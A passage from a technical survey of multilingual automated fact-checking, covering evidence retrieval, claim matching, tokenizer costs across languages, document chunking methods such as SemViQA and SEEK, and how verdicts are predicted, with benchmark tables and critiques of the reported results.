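Huang and colleagues then searched 347,557 BBC passages for evidence to check the claims in X-FACT, a dataset of real claims in 25 languages with seven verdict labels. They used an mBERT verifier to predict the verdicts. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

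| Source of evidence | Languages without training claims | Languages with training claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.25 | 36.91 |
| Google Search | 16.02 | **42.61** |
| Everything translated into English | 15.01 | 35.29 |
| BM25 | 17.43 | 38.29 |
| mDPR | 17.60 | 36.79 |
| CONCRETE | **19.83** | 40.53 |

CONCRETE did best on the languages without training claims, but it beat a verifier with no evidence by only 2.6 points. Translating everything into English did worst on both groups of languages. Google Search did best on the languages with training claims, probably in part because of leakage from fact-checking sites.

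Adding languages to the collection didn't help every claim. When Huang and colleagues removed the Indonesian passages, results improved for Dutch and Marathi, whose word order differs greatly from Indonesian's. Further tests with translated passages showed that the verifier, mBERT, used evidence in a distant language poorly. mBERT is small and old, so a current verifier may do better.

### What a mixed-language search costs

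AfrIFact's health articles allow a more controlled test, because the same articles and claims exist in all eleven languages. Azime and colleagues searched three collections: the articles in the claim's language only, the articles in all eleven languages, and the articles in all eleven languages plus the culture and news texts.

Searching in eleven languages instead of one makes the collection eleven times larger and gives each claim ten more correct answers, because translations of the right article also count as relevant. To separate these effects, Azime and colleagues scored the same searches in two ways. The stricter score requires the right article in every language. The more lenient score removes the correct articles in other languages from both the ranking and the answer key, so the search only has to find the article in the claim's own language, while the collection stays almost as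 large.

Enlarging the collection lowered the lenient scores somewhat, mostly when it grew from one language to eleven. Requiring the models to find the articles in other languages as well lowered the scores by roughly another 50 to 70%. The models therefore struggled more with matching a claim to text in another language than with searching a larger collection.

AfriE5-Large-instruct did best on the largest collection with the stricter score. Its nDCG@10 was 0.298 for English claims and averaged 0.222 for claims in the African languages, ranging from 0.172 in Yorùbá to 0.287 in Swahili. The other five models averaged between 0.091 and 0.134 on the African languages.

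This measure heavily penalises a model for missing translations, even when it finds the right article in the claim's own language. Suppose a claim has eleven relevant articles, and a model ranks the one in the claim's language first but finds none of the translations. The best possible sum for the top ten is about 4.54, so the model scores 1 / 4.54, or 0.22, although a fact-checker would already have the evidence. The drop of 50 to 70% therefore exaggerates the harm for claims with good evidence in their own language. It is more relevant to claims whose only evidence is in another language. Even so, five of the six models averaged well below the 0.22 in this example.

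### UrduFactCheck: searching in English for Urdu claims

The AfrIFact test compared embeddings directly and translated nothing at search time. UrduFactCheck translates the query instead. An LLM splits a text into separate claims and writes two search queries for each, one that states the claim and one that asks a question without giving away the answer. Google returns short snippets, and the LLM judges the claim true or false. Ahmad and colleagues compared three ways of searching:

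- Monolingual: search in Urdu and use whatever comes back.
- Translated: translate the query into English, search in English, and translate the snippets back into Urdu for the verifier.
- Thresholded: search in Urdu first, and add translated English evidence only if there are fewer than *τ* Urdu snippets.

If *E*(ur) is the Urdu evidence and *E*(en→ur) the English evidence translated into Urdu, the thresholded version gives the verifier:

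- *E* = *E*(ur) if it contains at least *τ* snippets, and otherwise *E*(ur) and *E*(en→ur) together.

They tuned *τ* on 631 claims with GPT-4o-mini. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased F1 from 0.56 to 0.62 and the total cost from $0.82 to $0.90. A threshold of 9 gave the same F1 for $1.13, so they chose 5. They tested all three strategies on FacTool-QA (233 claims) and BingCheck (142 claims). Each cell gives F1 on true claims and then on false ones, and the cost covers the model and the searches.

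| Model | Search | FacTool-QA | BingCheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Monolingual | 0.72 / 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.54 | $6.48 |
| GPT-4o | Thresholded, *τ* = 5 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.52 | $7.64 |
| GPT-4o | Translated | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.50 | $11.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Monolingual | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.48 | $1.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Thresholded, *τ* = 5 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.65 / 0.59 | $1.61 |
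| GPT-4o-mini | Translated | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.69 / 0.60 | $1.84 |

Translated search beat monolingual search in seven of the eight comparisons. It cost 71% more with GPT-4o and 26% more with GPT-4o-mini. The thresholded version helped GPT-4o-mini on BingCheck but otherwise made little difference, probably because the threshold depends only on the number of snippets, not their quality, so five irrelevant Urdu snippets are enough to prevent the English search.

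The test probably overstates how well searching in English works. Ahmad and colleagues built it from three English datasets, which GPT-4o translated into Urdu and native speakers corrected. English sources are likely to cover these claims, but they may not cover a rumour from a small town in Punjab.

On the true claims in FacTool-QA, every system also scored lower than a program that labels every claim true. That program gets an F1 of 0.86 on the true claims and 0 on the false ones. The best system recognised only 70% of the true claims. The verifier had no Not Enough Information label, so it may have labelled some true claims false because the evidence for them was weak.

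### Reusing an earlier fact-check

If someone has already checked a claim, the system can search for that fact-check instead of new evidence, which is called claim matching. A retriever ranks a database of fact-checked claims by their similarity to a new post, and then a person or another model decides whether one of them applies. If one does, the post gets the human fact-checker's verdict. Searching across languages is especially useful for claim matching because the same false story often spreads from country to country.

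Pikuliak and colleagues built MultiClaim, the main dataset for this task. It has 205,751 fact-checked claims in 39 languages and 28,092 social-media posts in 27. Professional fact-checkers linked the posts to the claims, through structured data in their articles and the warnings that Facebook and Instagram attach to posts. Of the 31,305 links, 4,212 connect a post with a fact-check in another language.

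The usual measure is success@10, the share of cases in which a correct fact-check appears among the first ten results. In 2023, the best English embedding model scored 0.83 within a language and 0.56 across languages on machine-translated text. Multilingual models scored at most 0.70 and 0.22 on the original text, so translation was clearly the better approach.

All of these scores are probably too low, because the recorded links between posts and fact-checks are incomplete. Pikuliak and colleagues checked the top ten results from each of six retrieval methods for 87 posts. They found 719 correct pairs, only 96 of which were in the dataset.

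*SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that extended MultiClaim with newer posts and fact-checks. The best of the 31 teams reached an average success@10 of 0.960 over ten languages when post and fact-check shared a language, and 0.859 in the cross-lingual track. Translating the texts into English no longer gave an advantage. TIFIN India translated everything into English and re-ranked the results with the LLM Qwen2.5-72B, while RACAI fine-tuned a multilingual embedding model with 9 billion parameters on the original texts. Both teams scored 0.938 within languages. Across languages, TIFIN India scored 0.810 and RACAI 0.825.

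The cross-lingual figure reflects performance on low-resource languages less than its name suggests. Of the 5,322 links in that test, 2,337 join a Hindi post to an English fact-check, and 1,923 join texts in the same language. The organisers included the same-language links so that systems couldn't skip every fact-check in the post's own language. Urdu posts account for 147 links and Bengali posts for 149. Hausa, Yorùbá and Wolof don't appear in the test.

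Results within a language also depend on how many fact-checks must be searched. The winner scored 1.00 in Malay and 0.99 in Thai, which each had fewer than 700 fact-checks, but 0.916 in English, which had 145,287. Peng and colleagues cite Polish and Turkish, which were missing from the training data, as evidence that systems do worse on unseen languages. Most teams scored below their average on Polish, but the winner scored slightly higher on it than on English, so missing training data can't be the whole explanation.

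### Deciding whether a match is real

A person or model still has to pick out the real matches from a list of ten candidates. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, tested seven LLMs released before the second half of 2024 on this step. They used 16,000 pairs of posts and fact-checks in 20 languages. Human annotators had marked 16% of the pairs as relevant. With ten solved examples in the prompt, Mistral Large reached a macro-F1 of 82.5% when the post and fact-check were in the same language and 80.5% when they were in different languages. Over all the models and prompts, scores were about 4.5 points lower for pairs in different languages.

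Translating the pairs into English helped most when a model handled the original languages badly. With solved examples, translation raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 60.6% to 77.0% on pairs in the same language. It lowered the score of Command R+, which its developer trained on 23 languages, from 83.2% to 81.9% in that model's best setting.

Vykopal and colleagues examined 420 wrong answers and found that in about 65% the model had accepted a pair merely because both texts were on the same topic, such as vaccination. Embedding models have a similar fault. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2025) found that some database entries were repeatedly retrieved for unrelated posts. A stray fragment of JavaScript ranked first for 12 posts. With multilingual E5, the top result's similarity score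 was always between 0.8 and 1.0, so a high score was not enough to tell a match from a near miss.

Adding an LLM filter can help a lot, depending on the LLM. E5 alone put a correct fact-check first for 38.8% of posts. With Qwen3 8B choosing among the candidates, this rose to 63.1%, but with Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 38.9%. Prompting Qwen3 14B in the language of the texts instead of English lowered its macro-F1 within languages by 9.2 points when the prompt was a bare question, but raised it by 3.2 points when the prompt also described the task.

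In *Claim2Vec*, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026) tried to improve the embeddings themselves by fine-tuning the multilingual model BGE-M3 on 28,000 pairs of matching claims. They treated the other claims in each batch as non-matches, much as CONCRETE does. They then tested how well the embeddings sort claims into clusters that a single fact-check could settle. The training claims were mostly about politics and the largest test set was mostly about COVID-19, so the model couldn't succeed just by memorizing topics.

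Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga measured agreement with the correct clusters by the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. On the largest test set, with 42,400 claims in 64 languages, the index rose only from 0.610 to 0.626. On a smaller and more ambiguous set, it rose from 0.644 to 0.762. The main improvement was fewer wrongly split clusters, with such errors falling from 8,474 to 6,383 on the large set. Clusters that mixed languages improved the most. Error rates remained high for some languages with plenty of speakers and text, such as Dutch and Czech. They have not yet tested the model on retrieving fact-checks, so its value for claim matching is unproven.

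### Why a match is not a verdict

Claim matching can't check a new claim. When the rumour about the Emir first spread, no fact-check of it existed in any language. This is why Huang and colleagues chose to retrieve evidence. Earlier fact-checks are probably scarcest for local rumours in languages that few fact-checkers work in.

Even when the database contains a fact-check of a very similar claim, the old verdict may not apply. Africa Check's verdict on the petrol graphic was about President Tinubu and a price of 200 naira a litre. A post that gives the price as 500 naira would have almost the same embedding, but it makes a different claim and might need a different check. A claim that schools will reopen on 18 January can be true one year and false the next. In MultiClaim, when posts and fact-checks were in the same language, the best embedding model had a success@10 of 0.72 on posts about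 COVID-19 and 0.83 on other posts. Pikuliak and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble picking the right COVID-19 fact-check from thousands of very similar ones.

Clustering can make this worse. The training and test clusters for Claim2Vec came from chains of matches. If claim A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even though A and C may differ in place or year.

The labels in these datasets don't show whether an earlier verdict applies to a new post either. In the 20-language test, a fact-check counted as relevant if the post implied the fact-check's claim and reading it might help someone assess the post. This standard suits a tool that shows earlier work to a fact-checker, but software that copies verdicts automatically would also have to compare the names, dates, places and numbers in the two claims.

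## Selecting passages from long documents

Once the retriever has found a useful page, the system has to choose which part the verifier will read. A long news report may have one relevant sentence among fifty, and many models can't process the whole report. XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens, and some embedding models accept only 256. The software usually drops everything past the limit, so a denial in the last paragraph has no effect on the verdict.

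Most systems therefore cut each document into chunks, rank the chunks against the claim, and pass the top few to the verifier. Suppose an article describes the rumour about the Emir of Kano in one paragraph and quotes the university's denial in the next. If a cut falls between them, the first chunk will probably match the claim best, because it repeats the rumour, and the denial may never reach the verifier. A chunk of two pages would hold both paragraphs, but also the Emir's travel plans and other university news. The extra text makes the chunk's embedding less similar to the claim's and adds noise for the verifier.

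### Why some languages run out of tokens sooner

The limits are set in tokens, not words, and the same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together in a training collection, so common English words become single tokens. Words from languages that are rare in the collection stay split into several tokens. In the worst case each token is a single byte, so a three-byte Amharic character takes three tokens.

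*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counts the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measures tokens per word in a different set of translated texts. Both papers test o200k, the tokenizer that GPT-5 uses. The two middle columns give their results relative to English. The last column uses the first of these columns to estimate how many English words' worth of content fits into 512 tokens.

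| Language | Tokens for the same text | Tokens per word | Content of 512 tokens, in English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 420 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.54 | 300 |
| Zulu | 1.62 | 2.26 | 260 |
| Wolof | 1.77 | 1.52 | 240 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 1.35 | 200 |
| Yorùbá | 3.14 | 1.85 | 130 |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.36 | 60 |

For chunking, the count for the same text is a better guide than the count per word, which makes Zulu look worse than it is because Zulu expresses in one word what English expresses in several. The texts also differ, since the Declaration is a legal document. XLM-R has its own tokenizer, so the figures in the last column don't apply to it exactly.

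The script is only part of the explanation. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Yorùbá had a higher ratio under GPT-4o's tokenizer than Bengali, Hindi, Tamil or Arabic, even though it uses the Latin alphabet. Its stacked tone marks and dots probably raise the ratio.

For many South Asian languages, part of the cause is a single tokenizer rule, which Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, traced to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Before merging anything, GPT-2's tokenizer splits text into words, defined as unbroken runs of letters. Nepali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu write most vowels as combining marks, which Unicode doesn't count as letters. The tokenizer therefore cuts a word at every vowel sign and can't merge across the cuts. The word "Nepali", written in its own script with three consonants and three vowel signs, becomes at least six tokens.

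Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers that differed only in whether the rule accepted marks. A Nepali word took 4.78 tokens on average with the old rule and 1.58 with the new one. Raising the share of Nepali in the training text from 5% to 95% changed the old tokenizer's result by only 1.7%, so collecting more Nepali would not have fixed it. The old rule was still present in 63.3% of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face. GPT-4o's tokenizer accepts marks, and XLM-R's uses a method that doesn't split at letters. DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer also accepts marks but still uses 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, because its training text contained little Nepali or other text in the same script.

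LLMs also tend to answer less accurately in languages with more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten LLMs on five subjects, mostly in African languages, and in all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. Scarce training text both raises tokens per word and lowers accuracy, so these results can't show how much a better tokenizer alone would help.

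### SemViQA: a fast search with a slower backup

Tran and colleagues designed SemViQA for Vietnamese documents that are too long for their models. ISE-DSC01, the larger of their two datasets, comes from a 2023 competition and has documents of up to 4,803 tokens. Each claim comes with its document, so the system doesn't search a collection. It only has to pick the sentence that serves as evidence, in these steps:

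1. Cut the document into sentences and compare each with the claim by TF-IDF. If a sentence has fewer than 60% as many tokens as the claim, join it to the one before, because short sentences often leave out the subject.
2. If the best sentence scores above a confidence threshold, select it and stop.
3. Otherwise, group whole sentences into sub-contexts of about 400 tokens, which leaves room for the claim within the 512-token limit. The longest document becomes about twelve sub-contexts.
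4. Run a question-answering model on each sub-context, with the claim in place of the question. If the model finds just one sentence, select it. If it finds different sentences in different sub-contexts, let TF-IDF choose among them. If it finds nothing, use TF-IDF's best sentence.

Tran and colleagues give an example of a claim that needs the slower question-answering model. The claim is that "it" (the metal caesium) melts at about 30 °C. TF-IDF picked a sentence on the metal's electronegativity, while the question-answering model picked the one that gives a melting point of 28 °C. Accuracy improved as they raised the threshold to about 0.5, then levelled off. They set the threshold by hand and warn that the same value may not suit other data.

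An ordinary question-answering model learns to predict where an answer starts and ends. SemViQA's model also gives each token *t* a probability *p*ₜ of belonging to the evidence. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss *L*, a measure of its errors:

- *L* = *L*(span) + *α* × *L*(tokens) + *L*(shape)
- *L*(tokens) = −average of [*y*ₜ ln *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) ln(1 − *p*ₜ)]
- *L*(shape) = *λ*₁ × average of *p*ₜ + *λ*₂ × average of (*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁)²

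*L*(span) is the usual penalty for a wrong start or end. In *L*(tokens), *y*ₜ is 1 for tokens in the correct evidence and 0 for all others, so it is always 0 for claims labelled NEI. The first part of *L*(shape) penalizes marking too many tokens, and the second penalizes marking scattered ones. The constants *α*, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ weight the parts.

For example, suppose the model gives the five tokens of a text probabilities of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.58, and the average squared difference between neighbours is 0.32. If it gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.58, but the average squared difference is 0.64. The second pattern has a higher penalty because evidence normally forms one continuous stretch.

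### What the slower model adds

The table below compares systems on both datasets. "QA" is the question-answering model ViMRC-large used on its own, and the SemViQA rows use the same model. Every system except Qwen2.5 uses the encoder Ernie-M for the verdict. Qwen2.5-3B is a small LLM from 2024 that Tran and colleagues fine-tuned to pick the evidence and give the verdict in one step. Scores are percentages, and times are for all of ISE-DSC01's test claims on one modest graphics card.

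| System | Evidence, ViWikiFC | Evidence, ISE-DSC01 | Strict, ViWikiFC | Strict, ISE-DSC01 | Seconds, ISE-DSC01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.50 | 79.02 | 70.21 | 76.58 | 381 |
| TF-IDF | 90.15 | 80.65 | 75.56 | 78.19 | 403 |
| QA | 92.49 | 58.91 | 77.38 | 56.62 | 9,833 |
| SemViQA Faster | 94.60 | 80.26 | 79.44 | 78.32 | 995 |
| SemViQA | 94.69 | 80.91 | 79.53 | 78.97 | 5,225 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.35 | 66.10 | 44.38 | 60.87 | 31,284 |

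When used alone, question-answering models found the right evidence for 92 to 93% of claims on ViWikiFC, whose documents are close to 512 tokens long, but for only 56 to 59% on ISE-DSC01. The datasets differ in other ways, but ViMRC-large fell by almost 34 points, while TF-IDF fell by less than 10. TF-IDF scores one sentence at a time and has no length limit, so most of ViMRC-large's extra loss is probably due to text beyond its limit.

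SemViQA avoids that loss, but plain TF-IDF also avoids it on ISE-DSC01. SemViQA's strict accuracy is 0.78 points higher than TF-IDF's, or about 42 of 5,396 claims, and it takes 13 times as long. SemViQA Faster, which processes all the sub-contexts of a claim in one batch, gets about seven more claims right than TF-IDF and takes 2.5 times as long. Tran and colleagues won the competition with 78.97% and the runner-up had 78.05%, so plain TF-IDF with Ernie-M would have come second.

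Even this small gain may not come from better evidence. SemViQA's evidence accuracy on ISE-DSC01 is 0.26 points above TF-IDF's, and the system also has a two-step verdict rule that the TF-IDF baseline lacks. The question-answering model helps more on ViWikiFC, where evidence accuracy rises by about 4.5 points and strict accuracy by 4. This is odd because the method is meant for long documents and ViWikiFC's are short. One possible reason is that a document with twelve sub-contexts gives the model twelve chances to pick a wrong sentence.

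The evidence scores for ISE-DSC01 may partly measure the accuracy of the verdict. With TF-IDF as the retriever, evidence accuracy is 76.61% when InfoXLM gives the verdict, 78.58% with XLM-R and 80.65% with Ernie-M, though the verdict model shouldn't affect which sentence TF-IDF selects. On ViWikiFC, the score is 90.15% with all three. A likely explanation is that NEI claims in ISE-DSC01 have no evidence sentence, so the system gets their evidence right by answering NEI and returning nothing.

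### SEEK: cutting where the topic changes

Splitting a document at a fixed limit of 400 or 512 tokens disregards its content. *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tries to split it where the topic changes. Semantic chunking, an older method with the same aim, compares each sentence with the next and cuts where their embeddings differ too much, so a short quotation or a badly translated sentence can cause a cut in the middle of an argument. SEEK compares groups of sentences instead.

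Take a web page of 101 sentences, which has 100 places where a cut could go. SEEK processes it as follows:

1. At each place *i*, average the embeddings of the three sentences before it to get *l*ᵢ, and of the three sentences after it to get *r*ᵢ.
2. Calculate the shift score, 1 − cos(*l*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ). A cosine of 0.6, for example, gives a shift of 0.4.
3. Smooth the scores by replacing each one with the average of itself and its two neighbours. A lone 0.4 between two scores of 0.1 drops to 0.2.
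4. Find the 95th percentile of the smoothed scores on this page and cut wherever the score reaches it. With 100 different scores, this means the five highest, so the page becomes six chunks of about 17 sentences on average.
5. Repeat a little text on both sides of each cut, so that a sentence at the edge keeps some of its context. Chunks also have a maximum length in tokens, which can force extra cuts.

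Because the threshold is a percentile, the number of cuts depends on the length of the page, not on how often the topic changes. A 12-sentence report on a single subject still gets one cut. Smoothing can also produce several adjacent cuts. Suppose the topic changes after sentence 40, and the shift scores at places 38 to 42 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The smoothed scores at places 39, 40 and 41 are then 0.40, 0.47 and 0.40. All three could be among the five highest on the page, in which case sentences 40 and 41 would each become a chunk of their own, apart from the overlap. Kumar and colleagues describe no step that merges such cuts.

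The system then embeds the claim and all the chunks with multilingual-e5-large-instruct. It takes the 20 chunks nearest to the claim, re-ranks them and gives the best five to the verifier. The re-ranking uses the same embedding model as the first search, so it can hardly change the order.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate SEEK with a Hindi article about a photo of a policewoman who, according to a viral post, worked in the area where her father drove a rickshaw. They report that the other two methods put the rumour in one chunk and her denial in the next, while SEEK kept both together. But a summary near the top of the article also denies that her father drove a rickshaw, and all three methods include it in their first chunk. A verifier given any of those first chunks could have refuted the claim.

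### How much SEEK improves the verdicts

Kumar and colleagues tested SEEK on two datasets. For each X-FACT claim, they downloaded up to five web pages returned by Google, whereas earlier work had used only the snippets from the results page. The other dataset, RU22FACT, has 16,033 claims about the war in Ukraine in English, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian, each with one source page. They used LoRA to fine-tune three LLMs from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The table gives Llama's macro-F1 and divides X-FACT into claims from familiar sources, claims from new sources in familiar languages, and claims in new languages.

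| Evidence | X-FACT, familiar sources | X-FACT, new sources | X-FACT, new languages | RU22FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google snippets | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.22 | – |
| Groups of sentences, up to 512 tokens | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Semantic chunking | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| SEEK | 0.67 | **0.41** | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| SEEK, all text translated into English | 0.65 | **0.41** | **0.36** | **0.90** |

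For familiar sources, replacing snippets with full pages cut in the simplest way raises the score from 0.40 to 0.65, and SEEK adds only another 0.02. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using full pages, though some of those pages may be fact-checks that state the verdict.

SEEK's larger macro-F1 gain, 0.10 on new sources, depends on very few claims. Llama got 241 claims right only with SEEK and 208 right only with the sentence groups, a net gain of 33 claims out of 2,368. By McNemar's test, which compares two such counts, this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.13). Macro-F1 can rise much more than accuracy when the gains fall on rare labels, such as "Other", which applies to only 11 of the new-source claims. For familiar sources, macro-F1 understates SEEK's advantage, since the net gain there is 160 of 3,826 claims and clearly not chance. In new languages, SEEK's net gain over sentence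 groups is 143 of 3,381 claims with Llama but only 3 with Gemma.

On RU22FACT, SEEK clearly beats both other chunking methods with all three models, but none of the dataset's languages is low-resource, and more than half of its claims are in English. Every method also passes five chunks to the verifier, whatever their length, and Kumar and colleagues describe SEEK's chunks as longer. Part of the gain could come from giving the verifier more text. Each claim has only one source page, so five chunks may cover most of it, as they would in the 101-sentence example. A test that gave every method the same number of tokens would show how much it matters where the text is cut.

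Nobody had marked the correct evidence in these pages, so Kumar and colleagues used a Llama model to judge whether the retrieved text was enough to check each claim. It rated the text as sufficient for 54.3% of X-FACT claims with SEEK, 41.9% with sentence groups and 32.8% with semantic chunking. This supports SEEK, but such a model may rate longer passages more highly.

For the last row of the table, they translated every claim and page into English before cutting the pages into passages and searching them, and used a small English embedding model. This changed little on RU22FACT or in X-FACT's familiar languages. In new languages, it raised Llama's score from 0.30 to 0.36, Mistral's from 0.27 to 0.37, and Gemma's from 0.24 to 0.37. Translation had hurt Huang and colleagues' older mBERT verifier on the same dataset, but better translation or the change of verifier could explain the difference.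 The test doesn't show whether translation improves the search or just gives the LLM text it handles better.

### Reading the whole document instead

Many recent LLMs accept 128,000 tokens or more, so a single page doesn't have to be split into chunks. Somide calculates that 128,000 tokens hold about 105,000 words of English, 78,000 of Hausa or 14,000 of Amharic. Even in Amharic, that is about 35 news reports of 400 words each. A retriever would still have to find the right pages among millions, but the LLM could then read each one in full.

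A model may not use all the text that fits in its context window. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini-high in 26 languages by asking them to find a number in a sentence hidden in the text of a book. With 8,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest. With 128,000 tokens, the gap was 34 points. The prompt let the models answer "none", and in many of the errors they gave this answer when the number was there. In fact-checking, the same error would label a claim NEI when it should be Supported or Refuted.

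Finding one sentence is also easier than most fact-checking. In *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight LLM in seven languages on tasks that required more than finding a passage. The gap between high- and low-resource languages was widest when the model had to combine several facts or recognise that information was missing. They estimate that the model effectively used less than 30% of the context length its developer advertised. Retrieving passages first helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

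Newer models have largely overcome the well-known tendency to miss information in the middle of a long input. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents and moved the one with the answer to five positions, using 500 questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. The difference between the best and worst positions averaged 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B but only 2.2 for GPT-5.2, or about 11 questions in 500. DeepSeek-V4 varied more, by 6.2 points in Arabic. Position had almost no effect on models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

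Position may matter even less in practice. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues, who found that position had only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval. Misleading passages also benefit from being near the beginning or end of the input, which cancels much of the correct passage's advantage.

The effect persists in some tasks, though. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 LLMs, including GPT-5, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in the UN's six official languages. When the models had to choose the sentence that filled a gap, they made the most errors with gaps near the beginning of the report. In passages where neighbouring sentences shared names and topics, they tended to choose by repeated names or connecting words such as "however" rather than by the sentence's role in the argument.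 Fact-checking articles present the same difficulty, because the rumour and its refutation mention the same people.

These two tests from 2026 cover only languages with a lot of text, such as Arabic and Spanish. Kim and colleagues found the growing gap in languages such as Swahili and Tamil when testing models from 2024 and early 2025. Current LLMs may well have closed much of that gap, but the 2026 tests don't show whether they have.

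Cost is the other obstacle. Providers charge by the token, and Somide estimates that the same work costs 7.36 times as much in Amharic as in English with GPT-5's tokenizer. This is probably a small expense for a newsroom that checks ten claims a day, and giving a strong LLM whole pages is simpler than tuning a chunking method. A group that screens thousands of posts on its own hardware has a stronger reason to select passages first. On ISE-DSC01, Qwen2.5-3B took almost nine hours to process the test claims, while TF-IDF with Ernie-M took under seven minutes and got many more of them right.

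## Predicting the verdict from claim and evidence

Once the system has selected its passages, the verifier compares them with the claim. Most researchers treat this step as textual entailment, now usually called natural language inference. The claim may follow from the evidence (Supported), contradict it (Refuted) or do neither (NEI).

### From two texts to three probabilities

An encoder takes the pair as a single sequence, with a marker at the start and a separator between the claim and the evidence. Take the rumour about the Emir of Kano again, with the sentence explaining that the video shows him at a public lecture. The encoder represents each token as a list of numbers that depends on all the other tokens, so "lecture" in the evidence can change how it represents "carry-over" in the claim. The list for the start marker usually stands for the whole pair. A small output layer turns that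 list into three scores, *z*, one for each label. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

- *p*(label) = exp(*z*(label)) / sum of exp(*z*) over the three labels

Scores of 1 for Supported, 2 for Refuted and 0 for NEI become probabilities of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the verdict is Refuted.

Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the output layer to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability *p* of the correct label:

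- cross-entropy loss = −ln *p*

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the annotators chose Refuted, 1.41 if they chose Supported and 2.41 if they chose NEI. A claim that the model already handles well still adds a little. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is 0.105, and thousands of such easy claims can outweigh the few hard ones. Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers introduced for finding objects in images, shrinks the loss on easy examples:

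- focal loss = −(1 − *p*)^*γ* × ln *p*

With *γ* = 2, the loss on the easy claim falls from 0.105 to 0.001. On a hard claim, where the model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.3, it falls from 1.204 to 0.590. The loss on the hard claim was about 11 times the loss on the easy one and is now about 560 times as large. Rare labels benefit indirectly, since a model that has seen few examples of a label tends to give it a low probability. Developers can also address rarity directly by giving each label its own weight in the loss or leaving out some examples of the common labels.

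An LLM usually writes the label as its answer. In some tests, the software instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to each label as a continuation of the prompt.

### SemViQA's two-step rule

In SemViQA, their Vietnamese system, Tran and colleagues use two encoders to reach a verdict:

1. A three-class model, trained with cross-entropy loss, gives probabilities for Supported, Refuted and NEI. If NEI is highest, the verdict is NEI.
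2. Otherwise, a two-class model, trained with focal loss, gives probabilities for Supported and Refuted only.
3. The system compares the highest probability from each model and uses the label with the higher one. If they are equal, the two-class model's label wins.

Suppose the three-class model gives Supported 0.48, Refuted 0.42 and NEI 0.10, and the two-class model gives Refuted 0.70 and Supported 0.30. The three-class model alone would output Supported, but the verdict is Refuted because the two-class model's 0.70 is higher than the three-class model's 0.48.

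This comparison favours the two-class model. Its two probabilities add up to 1, so the larger one is always at least 0.5, even when the model can't distinguish between the labels. The three-class model also assigns probability to NEI, so its top label can have a probability as low as 0.34. Whenever that top probability is 0.5 or less, the two-class model determines the verdict, however close its own two probabilities are.

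A fairer rule would first remove NEI from the three-class result, which would give Supported 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.42), or 0.53. Refuted still wins here with 0.70, but if the two-class model had given it only 0.52, SemViQA would still output Refuted while the adjusted rule would output Supported. Focal loss may reduce the bias a little, because it makes the two-class model less likely to produce probabilities close to 1.

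The rule also doesn't correct mistakes about NEI. If the three-class model wrongly picks NEI, the second model never runs. If it gives NEI a probability of 0.32 and the other two labels 0.35 and 0.33, the system must answer Supported or Refuted, although the evidence may well be insufficient.

Tran and colleagues didn't test the rule separately, but their results on ISE-DSC01 suggest that it adds little. SemViQA's verdict accuracy there was only 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than plain TF-IDF's, depending on the encoder. Some of that gain probably comes from the rule, since its evidence was hardly better than TF-IDF's, but the rule requires a second verdict model of 560 million parameters. The competition ranked teams by strict accuracy, so SemViQA won despite coming third among the top five teams on verdict accuracy, with 82.54% against 84.76% for the best.

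### Small encoders against larger LLMs

SemViQA's verifiers are encoders, and researchers disagree about whether LLMs would do better. In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model on X-FACT, which has seven verdict labels. They trained on 19,079 claims in 13 languages. The scores are macro-F1 in percent.

| Model | Parameters | Method | Familiar sources | New sources | New languages |
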